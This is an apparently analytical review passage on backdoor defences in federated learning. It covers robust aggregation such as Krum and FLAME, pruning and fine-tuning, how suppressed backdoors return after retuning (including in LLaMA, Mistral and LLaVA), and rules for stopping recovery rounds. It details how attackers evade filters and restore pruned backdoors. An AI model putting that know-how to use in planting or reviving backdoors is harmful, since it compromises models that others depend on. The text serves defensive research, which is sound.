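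Fine-tuning alone failed against a single attacker in the main comparison, which used a clipping limit of 2. That limit may have put it at a disadvantage, because limits of 5 and 10 removed the backdoor in a preliminary test with one attacker. With eight attackers, none of the limits removed the backdoor.

Krum followed by fine-tuning was the only combination that kept attack success below 50% in all eight settings (four attacker counts, each with two trigger styles). Fenaux and colleagues count anything below 50% as a successful defence. This threshold is generous, since with eight attackers the backdoor still worked on more than a third of triggered images.

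The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small because fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points compared with Krum alone. But Krum itself also lowers accuracy a lot. Without any defence, the backdoored models had a clean accuracy of 83% to 85% before fine-tuning, so the full procedure lowered it by 7 to 9 points. Norm bounding kept accuracy near 84% and worked against one or two attackers, which makes it attractive if the server expects very few.

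With only 500 clean images, attack success after Krum and fine-tuning was 9.7% to 20.2% for the same trigger, but clean accuracy fell to between 59% and 64%. The other combinations also stopped more backdoors than they had with 2,000 images, sometimes with a severe loss of accuracy. Median of means with one attacker ended at 33% accuracy, even though that attacker had failed to plant a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the small dataset and overwrites much of what it had learned, including the backdoor.

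In a separate test of Krum and fine-tuning with 100 to 5,000 images, most of the accuracy gain came at the smaller sizes. Going from 100 to 500 images added about 25 points, while going from 2,000 to 5,000 added 2.3. The average attack success rate stayed below 50% at every size, but one run with 100 images ended at 67.7%.

On MNIST, with 2,400 clean images on the server, attack success was at most 23.9% and clean accuracy was at least 97.4%. A model trained only on those images reached 94.7%, so using the clients' data under this defence added about 3 points of accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues do not make this comparison for CIFAR-10, where the clients' data probably matters more.

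### Whether the theory explains the results

Fenaux and colleagues also tested older attacks that do not adapt to the defence. They class model replacement, which enlarges the attacker's update, as a large-deviation attack and Neurotoxin as a small-deviation one. Krum should therefore stop model replacement, and fine-tuning should remove Neurotoxin's backdoor. The results were the other way round (clean accuracy, then attack success):

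| Attack | Krum, before fine-tuning | Krum, then fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 10.0% / 100% | 73.4% / 14.3% | 78.5% / 6.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 70.7% / 4.2% | 72.9% / 4.2% | 82.1% / 99.0% |

Krum failed to stop model replacement, which reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes. Fine-tuning repaired the model. Fine-tuning barely weakened Neurotoxin's backdoor, but Krum blocked it during training.

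*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, offers an explanation for Krum's failure. When several attackers enlarge their updates in the same round, the updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum gives them good scores and may not reject them.

The combination still worked in both cases, so there is still a practical reason to use two different defences. But the size of an attacker's update does not reliably predict which defence will stop it. An attacker could also look for a backdoor that passes Krum and resists fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues tested Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning, against the clipped version without Krum, and attack success fell from 95.5% to 35.7% with eight attackers. They did not test an attack optimised against both stages at once. They argue that their attacks already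 cover this case because they use the largest update that the filter accepts, but that holds only if larger updates are always harder to clean away.

### The claim about pruning and fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues reject the defence of Wu and colleagues, arguing that attacks with large updates should defeat it because it combines two removal methods. They did not test this defence or any other form of pruning. Their evidence is that clipped super-fine-tuning fails when used alone, which does not show that it would fail after pruning.

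Two removal methods can target different parts of a model, as when pruning targets dormant neurons and fine-tuning targets active ones. On MNIST, combining pruning with zeroing extreme weights worked far better than either alone. Adding a second method would not have helped this much if all removal methods missed the same things.

*Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, by Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, reports a similar result from combining two defences that both work during training. The first filters clients by the changes to the last layer's biases, the constants added to each class's score. The second, a robust learning rate, reverses the change to any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. On handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, 30% of them malicious, attack success was 98.7% with the filter alone, 99.9% with the robust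 learning rate alone and 1.5% with both. Clean accuracy with both was 93.2%.

Wu and colleagues' full procedure succeeded by Fenaux and colleagues' 50% criterion, because it kept attack success below 50% for all nine CIFAR-10 backdoors. This also makes the rejection look premature. Average attack success was 32.7%, close to Krum's 36.3% for the same proportion of attackers, although the tests are not equivalent because Wu and colleagues' attackers did not adapt to the defence.

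The better objection is that the attackers take part in the fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' recovery rounds amount to further federated training rather than a removal method. They have no filter, so attackers can still send enlarged updates, however well the pruning works.

### Adding a filter to the recovery rounds

A server could filter the recovery rounds by replacing the plain average with a robust rule $A$:

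$$w'_{t+1} = w'_t + A(\Delta w'_1, \ldots, \Delta w'_N)$$

With Krum, for example, $A$ returns a single client's update. The server would prune the model, run the filtered rounds and then clean the model again by fine-tuning on trusted data or zeroing extreme weights. Unlike the one-off exclusion in FedUP, a filter gives the server another chance each round to stop an attacker it has missed.

Fenaux and colleagues filter updates during the original training, so they don't directly test this arrangement. Dao and colleagues come closer. They took a CIFAR-10 model already trained for 2,000 rounds, trained it for 300 more with each defence in place and no attack, and then let the attackers join for another 300. The experiment used 100 clients with non-IID data, 10% of them malicious, and ten random clients took part in each round. The table shows average attack success over the last 30 attack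 rounds. In the single-round attack, all the attackers sent enlarged updates at once. The A3FL attack optimises its trigger against the model.

| Aggregation | Fixed trigger, many rounds | Fixed trigger, single round | A3FL, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 31.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

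Krum worked best against persistent attackers, and norm bounding worked best against the single-round attack, which is the obvious threat to a short recovery. A server could limit the length of every update and then apply Krum, but Dao and colleagues do not report that combination.

A filter that discards honest updates can be worse than no filter. With FLAME, which clusters the updates, clips them and adds noise, the fixed-trigger attack succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% with plain averaging. FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and about 96% of the updates it discarded were honest. If one of ten clients is malicious and a filter removes four honest ones, the attacker's share of the average rises from a tenth to a sixth.

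FLAME's performance depends heavily on the setting. It caught almost every attacker in tests by Abacha and colleagues, who had four attackers among 20 clients. Dao and colleagues had about one attacker among the ten clients sampled in each round, and worked on an already trained model.

Another attack with an optimised trigger, IBA, reached a 100% success rate against every filter in this test except the robust learning rate, which held it to 60.8%. The trigger imitates features of the target class, so it fooled the model up to 60% of the time even before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates. Filtering recovery updates cannot prevent that part of the attack.

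Recovery takes far fewer rounds than this test, so a persistent attacker has less time to get past a filter. But the pruned model has damage to repair, so honest updates will probably be larger than in a fully trained model, making a malicious update harder to detect.

### Filters on non-IID data

Non-IID data spreads honest updates apart. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum may then alternate between groups of honest clients or choose a malicious update that lies between them.

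A made-up example with one weight and five clients shows the second problem. The honest clients' updates average 0 in both cases, and the attacker sends 0.3. With one assumed attacker, Krum adds up the distances from each update to its two nearest neighbors.

| Data | Honest updates | Honest scores | Attacker's score | Krum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 (honest) |
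| Non-IID | −2.0, −0.8, 0.8, 2.0 | 3.5, 2.3, 1.7, 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 (attacker) |

The attacker's distance from the honest average is the same in both rows. In Fenaux and colleagues' terms, a filter lets through larger deviations when data is non-IID, so the cleaning stage has to remove stronger backdoors.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared attacks on IID and non-IID traffic-sign data, with 15% of clients malicious. Under Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, A3FL's success rate rose from 4.9% on IID data to 85.1% on non-IID data, and Neurotoxin's rose from 6.0% to 77.3%. Under trimmed mean, the rates barely changed, at about 11% for Neurotoxin and 40% for A3FL. These figures come from decentralised learning, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours rather than through a server. Each client sees only part of the network, so a server that sees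 every update might filter them better.

Filtering also affects honest clients. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the lasting loss of accuracy from discarding unusual but honest updates a "robustness tax". This loss could be especially large after pruning. If pruning has damaged the model's recognition of one class, the few clients with that class will send the most distinctive updates, and a filter may reject them even though the model needs them to recover. Krum adds another problem because it keeps only one client's update per round. If that client has only three of ten classes, the model trains on only those three in that round. Romandini and colleagues found that non-IID data typically needs more recovery rounds even without a filter, and every extra round gives an attacker the filter has missed another opportunity to restore the backdoor.

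Researchers have tried to make filters tolerate this variation. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, includes a step that reduces the differences between honest updates before the filter runs. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the filter to the spread of each round's updates, making it more sensitive when they are close together and more cautious when they are far apart. However, a wide spread can come from honest differences or from an aggressive attack, and the server cannot tell which from the spread alone.

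A filter that measures distance over the whole model can also miss a change to a small part of it. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, confined their attack to the few layers that matter most to the backdoor. It succeeded 97.0% of the time against FLAME on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary BadNets attack. They did not clean the model afterwards, so the result shows only that the filter fails when used alone.

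Fenaux and colleagues tested their complete defence on moderately non-IID data. Their attack again defeated Krum, succeeding between 96.8% and 99.99% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to below 50% for every number of attackers, with clean accuracy between 72.6% and 74.3%. The cleaning stage can therefore make up for a filter that has failed completely, but it relied on 2,000 representative images. A server without such images would have to depend much more on the filter.

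## How easily the backdoor returns

A low attack success rate after pruning may mean that the server removed the backdoor, and attackers would have to plant it again from scratch. It may also mean that the server only suppressed the backdoor, so the trigger no longer works, but most of what the attackers trained is still in the weights and a little retraining can bring it back. A test on triggered images gives the same result in both cases. The CIFAR-10 backdoors that returned during Wu and colleagues' recovery rounds could have been removed and planted again, or only suppressed and then restored.

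Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer a formal definition of complete removal. The cleaned model $f_u$ must give the same outputs as a model $f_c$ that learned only the clean task:

$$f_u(x) = f_c(x) \quad \text{for every clean input and every triggered input } x$$

This test is stricter than requiring a low attack success rate, but it still compares only outputs. A model could meet it even if some neurons still detected the trigger but no longer passed the signal on, and a few training steps might reconnect them. For recovery rounds, it is more useful to measure how much poisoned training it takes to bring the backdoor back, compared with how much it takes to implant one in a model that never had one.

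### Trigger detectors that survive pruning

If pruning removes only the weights that connect trigger-detecting neurons to the attacker's label, the attack stops working but the detectors remain. These neurons still respond strongly to triggered images, so training on a few poisoned images can quickly restore the connection. If the detectors are gone too, training has to rebuild them before the backdoor can return.

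Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of this machinery survives. They pick out the neurons in each layer that react most to the trigger, then compare their activations in three models: the backdoored one (A), the same model after a defence (D) and a clean one (C). If $S_{D,A}$ is the similarity between D and A in one layer, the backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

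$$\frac{S_{D,A}-S_{C,A}}{S_{A,A}-S_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean model. It stayed high after defences that had cut attack success almost to zero. It was notably high for FST, a fine-tuning method that resets the final classification layers, as one would expect if FST cuts the connection but leaves the detectors intact. A server can't compute this coefficient, because it has neither the trigger nor a clean model.

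They then searched for a slightly altered trigger that would work on the defended model, without changing any weights. With full access to the model, which every federated client has, the altered trigger worked 96.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 after FT-SAM, compared with 4.4% for the original. But the same search succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 models, against 93.9% on defended ones, so most of the effect there had nothing to do with a leftover backdoor. The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence of a leftover backdoor, because the search succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean models and 71.0% on defended ones.

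### Zeroed weights that can grow back

A weight that is set to zero only once can change again in later training. Romandini and colleagues call FedUP's method soft pruning because the remaining clients can retrain the zeroed weights. An attacker who is still present can also push those weights back towards their old values.

An attacker may not even have to train to restore the backdoor. Every client received the global model before the server pruned it, so the attacker can keep a copy and work out exactly what pruning removed. Suppose pruning set a weight of 0.8 to zero and there are ten equally weighted clients. If the attacker reports a change of 8 and the honest clients leave the weight at zero, averaging the changes restores the full 0.8 in one round.

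The server can prevent this by removing the weights for good. It keeps a mask $M$, with a 0 for every removed weight and a 1 for every other, and multiplies the model by it after each round:

$$w_{t+1} = M \odot \Big(w_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Delta w_k\Big)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Clients cannot get around the mask, because the server applies it after averaging. The mask also works under secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum of the updates.

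Whole neurons behave a little differently from single weights. If a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, their gradients are zero too, so honest training will leave the neuron dead even without a mask. The mask is still useful because an attacker can write its update by hand, without using gradients.

Honest clients also lose the removed weights. This should have little effect on accuracy when the weights belong to dormant neurons, but with FedUP it could make part of the accuracy loss permanent.

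### Learning the backdoor afresh

A mask doesn't protect the neurons that remain, so attackers can train a new backdoor into them, as they could in any other model. Recent tests on language models show that attackers need very little to do this.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters with ten clients for 20 rounds. Up to four of the clients were malicious and multiplied their updates by only 1.2. In one task, the backdoor made the model give negative answers when the trigger appeared. With plain averaging, LLaMA gave these answers 44% to 92% of the time with the trigger, depending on the attack, and at most 3% of the time without it. On Mistral, the backdoor worked 7% to 38% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the wide variation partly to the limited training capacity of federated fine-tuning.

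A backdoor attack can succeed with little poisoned data. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports attack success above 70% with a poisoning ratio of 2%. The backdoor signal also peaked sooner as the share of affected clients grew, with the number of rounds to the peak falling almost linearly.

Neither test started from a pruned model. The tests show that attackers who remain in training can plant a backdoor where none existed, so even if pruning removed the backdoor completely, recovery rounds that include attackers would not be safe.

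### A toy model of the rebound

A simple calculation shows how the attackers' and honest clients' efforts might balance out over several rounds. It is an illustration and not a prediction of attack success. Let $b$ be the strength of the backdoor, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as strong as the attacker wants), and let one of $N$ clients be malicious. After each round,

$$b_{\text{next}} = b + \frac{g}{N}(1-b) - h\,b$$

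The attacker closes a fraction $g/N$ of the remaining gap, where $g$ is the factor by which it enlarges its update and $N$ is the number of clients, which is ten in the table. Honest training removes a fraction $h$ of the existing backdoor.

| Enlargement $g$ | Erosion $h$ | $b$ at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1 |
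| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0 (no attacker) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in how well pruning worked. In one the backdoor is gone at the start and in the other it is almost intact, yet both end at 0.67. The level comes from setting $b_{\text{next}} = b$:

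$$b^* = \frac{g/N}{g/N + h}$$

Neither the starting value nor the number of rounds appears in it. If the attacker stays, extra rounds therefore bring the model closer to the balance between the attacker and the honest clients, rather than removing the attacker's influence. With $g = 1$ and ten clients, $h$ would have to reach 0.9 to hold that balance down to 0.1. The value goes to zero only in the last row, where the attacker has left, and this natural forgetting is slow.

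A larger federation weakens the returning backdoor, which levels off at 0.17 with 100 clients, one attacker and the same erosion. The attacker can cancel this benefit by enlarging its update, since $g = 10$ among 100 clients has the same effect as $g = 1$ among ten.

The model is very simplified. Real attack success may not rise smoothly with $b$, because a classifier outputs the attacker's label only when that label has the highest score. Attack success could therefore stay near zero for several rounds and then jump. The model can also greatly overestimate how much of the backdoor returns in real systems. If four attackers each use $g = 1.2$, as in the largest attacks in *FedGraph*, it predicts that $b$ will exceed 0.99 within ten rounds, but measured attack success after 20 rounds was sometimes below 10%.

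It also sets $b = 0$ for both a suppressed backdoor and an absent one. If pruning leaves the trigger detectors in place, each poisoned update should achieve more than the predicted $g/N$. Researchers have tested whether this happens in models trained in one place.

### Retuning models that looked clean

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) cleaned backdoored image networks with five existing defences, then retrained them on data that included a few poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, they retrained the networks for five passes over 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned, depending on the attack.

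Two control models went through the same retuning. One had never had a backdoor, and the other had been backdoored and then cleaned by "exact purification", which means fine-tuning on images that carry the true trigger but have the correct labels. A real defender could do this only if they knew the trigger.

The table shows attack success before and after retuning for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. SSBA uses an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, and the label-consistent attack keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images.

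| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images in retuning | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP (pruning) | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |

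Across all settings, ANP models regained about 82% attack success on average and FST models about 85%. One poisoned image among a thousand almost completely restored the Blend backdoor in the FST model, but the same image raised attack success to only 8.1% in a model that had never had the backdoor. This is strong evidence that the backdoor had been suppressed rather than removed, because if the images had taught a new backdoor, the clean model should have learned it too.

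The gap depends on using few poisoned images. Min and colleagues acknowledge that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise attack success even in a clean model. Beyond that number, the test increasingly measures how easily a model learns a new backdoor rather than how easily an old one returns.

An attacker who can no longer train the model can also exploit a suppressed backdoor. Min and colleagues trained a small network to produce a faint change for each input that imitates the effect of retuning. Adding these changes to triggered images raised attack success on the cleaned models by 66 points on average. They penalised changes that also fooled the exactly purified model, and the resulting changes had little effect on clean models. This makes their result better evidence of a leftover backdoor than Zhu, Liang and Wu's altered triggers on CIFAR-10.

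### How far the cleaned model has moved

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues looked at the models on the straight line between the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the cleaned weights $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The interpolated model is the backdoored model at $t = 0$ and the cleaned one at $t = 1$. At $t = 0.5$, every weight is halfway between the two. Models from the ordinary defences regained more than 20% attack success once $t$ fell below 0.5. With exact purification, the attack kept failing until $t$ was below 0.2, when more than 80% of each weight came from the backdoored model.

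On this account, ordinary defences stop changing the weights as soon as the trigger fails, when the model is still close to the backdoored one. A short retuning can then move the weights back to where the trigger works. Exact purification moves them much further from the backdoored model, so the same retuning isn't enough to restore the backdoor.

Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), tries to move the model further without knowing the trigger. It uses clean images plus synthetic triggered images with correct labels, which come from BTI-DBF, an existing defence that reconstructs triggers. In each training step, the server:

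1. takes the difference $W_d = W_0 - W$ between the backdoored and the current weights;
2. moves a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored model, to $W + \rho\,W_d/\|W_d\|_2$, where the backdoor is stronger;
3. computes the gradient there;
4. applies that gradient to the current weights $W$.

The training thus keeps correcting the backdoor even after it has stopped working at $W$ itself. In the ResNet-18 test from the table, attack success after retuning averaged 4.6% with PAM, compared with about 92% for BTI-DBF alone. Both use the same kind of synthetic images, so this comparison supports the path explanation fairly directly. Clean accuracy was about 2 points below the backdoored model's. With PAM, attack success after retuning averaged 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

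On CIFAR-10, though, Min and colleagues used $\rho = 0.5$ for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A real defender does not know which attack it faces. They suggest choosing the largest $\rho$ that keeps clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%, and report that the result changes little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3.

### A harder test for the remedy

PAM did much worse when Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the retuning test with ten attacks, including several that entangle the backdoor with ordinary image features. All defences could use 5% of the clean training data. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the undefended models had a clean accuracy of 90.3%.

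| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP (pruning) | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |

BI-BAU, the paper's own method, trains the model with correct labels on altered images that still show their original content but that the backdoored model assigns to the attacker's label. It worked nearly as well as training on the real trigger, but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points.

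Zhu, Wei and colleagues blame PAM's failures on its synthetic triggers, which BTI-DBF reconstructs poorly when clean and backdoor features overlap. That is plausible for Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass and which returned to 82.5%. It does not explain why BadNets, the simplest attack, returned to 58.1% after PAM, compared with 3.9% in the original PAM paper. ANP's BadNets result after retuning differed in the other direction, at 3.6% in these tests and 100% in the original PAM paper. The results evidently depend heavily on the details of the retuning and of each defence, so figures such as 82% or 45% are not fixed properties of a method.

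Even fine-tuning on correctly labeled images with the real trigger failed badly against one attack, Refool. Its success rate was only 2.6% after this fine-tuning, but retuning raised it to 70.8%. Either some of the backdoor survived the fine-tuning, or the reflections that Refool uses as triggers are easy to relearn.

### Re-poisoning a vision-language model

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes a similar test on LLaVA. The researchers took captioning models that had been defended against a backdoor and trained them further on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. In models cleaned by fine-pruning or by CLP, which prunes channels with unusually strong weights, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate. The original attack had typically used 300 poisoned samples out of 3,000.

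Fine-pruning gives the clearer result because it seemed to have removed the backdoor before fine-tuning. It had cut attack success to 0.6% for the BadNets trigger and 3.7% for TrojVLM, the other attack in this test. CLP had left the two attacks at 60% and 51%, so much of the attack success measured after fine-tuning was already there.

The paper also has a direct measurement of what the defences left behind. The researchers compared the weight changes from backdoored and clean fine-tuning and found that most pointed in similar directions, while a few were almost at right angles to anything in the clean model. Deleting the changes along those few directions reduced attack success to zero. They then calculated how much of these changes each defence preserves:

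$$r = \frac{\sum_l \|(\Delta W'_l)^{\top} D_l\|^2}{\sum_l \|(\Delta W_l)^{\top} D_l\|^2}$$

Here $D_l$ holds the backdoor directions in layer $l$, and $\Delta W_l$ and $\Delta W'_l$ are the weight changes before and after the defence. A defence that erased the changes completely would score 0. Every existing defence tested, including fine-pruning, scored at least 0.93. Pruning stopped the trigger from working but left almost all of the attacker's weight changes along those directions in place.

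OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, subtracts these directions and scored at most 0.17. Attack success against its models rose much more slowly during re-poisoning. The experiment did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so some of the rebound from 50 samples could be the models learning the backdoor from scratch. But that alone would not explain why the pruned models relearned it so much faster than the OrthoPurify ones.

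A federated server could not easily use OrthoPurify, because it needs the model's weights from before the attack. Those weights are public for LLaVA, but they may not exist for a model that clients have trained from scratch.

### From one trainer to many clients

In all these tests, one party ran the retraining and kept the result. In a federated round, averaging with honest updates might weaken the same change too much for it to restore the backdoor. None of the tests used FedUP or pruning based on clients' rankings or votes, so they don't give a rebound rate for those methods.

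Other differences favour the federated attacker. Min and colleagues used at most 1% poisoned images when retuning on CIFAR-10. If one client in ten poisons a tenth of its data, it matches that 1%. The client can also poison more of its data, enlarge its update and try again every round, and it may still have the old model.

Whether a backdoor was suppressed or removed probably matters most when attackers have little influence, for instance when a detector has excluded all but one of them or a filter blocks most of their updates. The few malicious updates that still get through could restore a suppressed backdoor but might not restore a removed one. If several attackers take part freely, they can plant the backdoor again in either case.

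A federated experiment could separate these effects by comparing two models, one backdoored and one clean, pruned in the same way to the same clean accuracy. Both would go through identical recovery rounds with zero, one, two and four attackers among the clients, with and without enlarged updates from those attackers. Researchers would measure attack success after every round. The clean model would show how fast attackers can plant a backdoor from scratch. If attack success rose faster in the backdoored model, the difference would come from what pruning left behind. Repeating the runs with a permanent mask on the pruned weights would show how much of that difference depends on those weights growing back.

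Another version of this test takes less computation because it needs no clean model. The attackers would train the pruned model on its old trigger in some runs and on an equally simple new trigger in others. The researchers would then repeat the test with the triggers' roles swapped, in case one is easier to learn. If the old trigger consistently took fewer rounds to learn than the new one, that would mean pruning had only suppressed it.

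## When to stop the fine-tuning rounds

When attackers take part in the recovery rounds, each extra round gives them another chance to restore the backdoor, but stopping too soon leaves the model less accurate than it could be. The server doesn't have the trigger, so it has to choose the stopping point based on clean accuracy alone.

### Four stopping rules

Let $a_t$ be the model's accuracy on the validation set after recovery round $t$, with $a_0$ for the pruned model before any recovery. A server could use any of these rules:

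1. First stall: after each round, compare $a_t$ with $a_{t-1}$. If accuracy has not risen, stop and keep the previous round's model.
2. Target accuracy: choose a target $T$ in advance. Stop after the first round in which $a_t > T$.
3. Patience: choose a number $p$. Record the best accuracy so far and count the rounds since it last improved. Stop when the count reaches $p$, and keep the best model.
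4. Fixed budget: choose a number of rounds $B$, run exactly that many and keep the last model.

Wu and colleagues describe the first rule in their text, and in the preprint the server also stops if accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning usually took about ten rounds. Their pseudocode uses the second rule instead, with a loop that runs until accuracy passes a threshold. A pruned network may never reach the threshold because it has lost some of its neurons, and in that case the server never stops. As written, the loop cannot end once it has started because no step inside it measures accuracy again, though this is probably just an omission.

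In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a pruned network outside federated learning. They stop when the error on a validation set has not improved for a chosen number of passes over the data (the "patience").

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When to Stop Federated Learning*, use a variant that resets the count whenever accuracy is higher than in the previous round, even if it is still below the best so far. If accuracy alternated between 85.9% and 86.1%, the count would never reach two, and training would run for the maximum number of rounds.

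### The four rules on one accuracy curve

In this invented example, pruning has lowered accuracy to 82.0% on 1,000 validation images. The last column shows attack success, which the server cannot measure.

| Round | Clean accuracy | Attack success (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 4% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 6% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 9% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 13% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 24% |
| 6 | 86.0% | 30% |
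| 7 | 86.3% | 36% |
| 8 | 86.2% | 42% |
| 9 | 86.2% | 47% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 52% |
| 11 | 86.2% | 56% |
| 12 | 86.2% | 60% |

The rules give very different models:

| Rule | Rounds run | Model kept | Clean accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stall | 3 | Round 2 | 85.2% / 9% |
| Target of 86% | 5 | Round 5 | 86.1% / 24% |
| Target of 87% | Never stops | None | None |
| Patience of 3 | 10 | Round 7 | 86.3% / 36% |
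| Budget of 12 | 12 | Round 12 | 86.2% / 60% |

The first-stall rule gives the safest model here only because accuracy happened to dip in round 3. The rules use only clean accuracy, so each would have stopped in the same round even if attack success had stayed at 4% throughout. In that case, stopping at the first stall would have lost about a point of accuracy for no benefit.

Attack success can keep rising after accuracy levels off because the attackers that Wu and colleagues study train on ordinary images as well as triggered ones, so their updates need not reduce clean accuracy. Honest clients' updates become small once they have repaired most of the damage, and the single-round attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues works best at that point. The patience rule makes the server run its last $p$ rounds under these conditions.

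Attackers can also influence when fine-tuning stops. Under the target rule, they could hold accuracy just below the target. Under the patience rule, they could lower accuracy at first and then do a little less damage each round, so that the model seems to keep improving. A fixed budget prevents this. But an attacker who knows the budget can save its enlarged update for the last round, so the server should keep the budget secret.

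### How much of the curve is noise

A validation set is only a sample, so the measured accuracy differs somewhat from the true one. For a model with true accuracy $a$, tested on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. Another 1,000 images could easily give a figure two points higher or lower. In the example, accuracy stays within half a point from round 4 onwards.

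Comparing two rounds is more precise than this suggests if the server uses the same images for both. Most images get the same result from both models, so only the others add noise to the comparison. If the newer model corrects $b$ of the older one's mistakes and makes $c$ new ones, the change in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose $b = 18$ and $c = 12$. Accuracy has risen by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.55 points, so the gain could easily be chance. If each round had used a fresh set of 1,000 images, the standard error would have been nearly 1.6 points.

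The server can allow for this by ignoring small gains. If the patience rule in the example counted only accuracy gains of at least one point, the server would stop after round 5 instead of round 10. It could then keep the round 5 model, with 86.1% accuracy and 24% attack success, rather than the round 7 model, with 86.3% and 36%. The difference in accuracy is two images out of 1,000.

Some defenders would have far fewer images. In their smallest test, Dunnett and colleagues gave the defender two images per class and set one of them aside for validation. On CIFAR-10, that leaves ten validation images, so one image changes accuracy by ten percentage points. The numerical error they monitor changes more smoothly than accuracy because it also reflects the model's confidence, but ten images are still a poor sample of what the model will have to classify.

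Lee and colleagues measured how validation set size and patience affect when training stops. They trained a chest X-ray classifier on 100 clients with non-IID data, using 10 to 100 validation images for each of 14 classes and a patience of 1, 5 or 10 rounds. With 20 or fewer images per class, or a patience of 1, training stopped 20 to 75 rounds away from the round with the best test accuracy. They recommend at least 50 images per class and a patience of 10. This is sensible when all clients are honest, but a patience of 10 rounds is as long as Wu and colleagues' entire recovery usually took.

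### Stopping without real validation images

In that X-ray experiment, the server needed no patient data because it used an image generator before training to produce synthetic X-rays from short descriptions of each diagnosis. With ordinary federated averaging, the server stopped after about 48 rounds, when accuracy was only 0.7 points below the best, which came at round 91. The experiment had no attackers, and training started from scratch rather than from a pruned model. If attackers had been present, stopping early would have been well worth the small loss of accuracy, because they would have had 43 fewer rounds than if training had continued to the best round.

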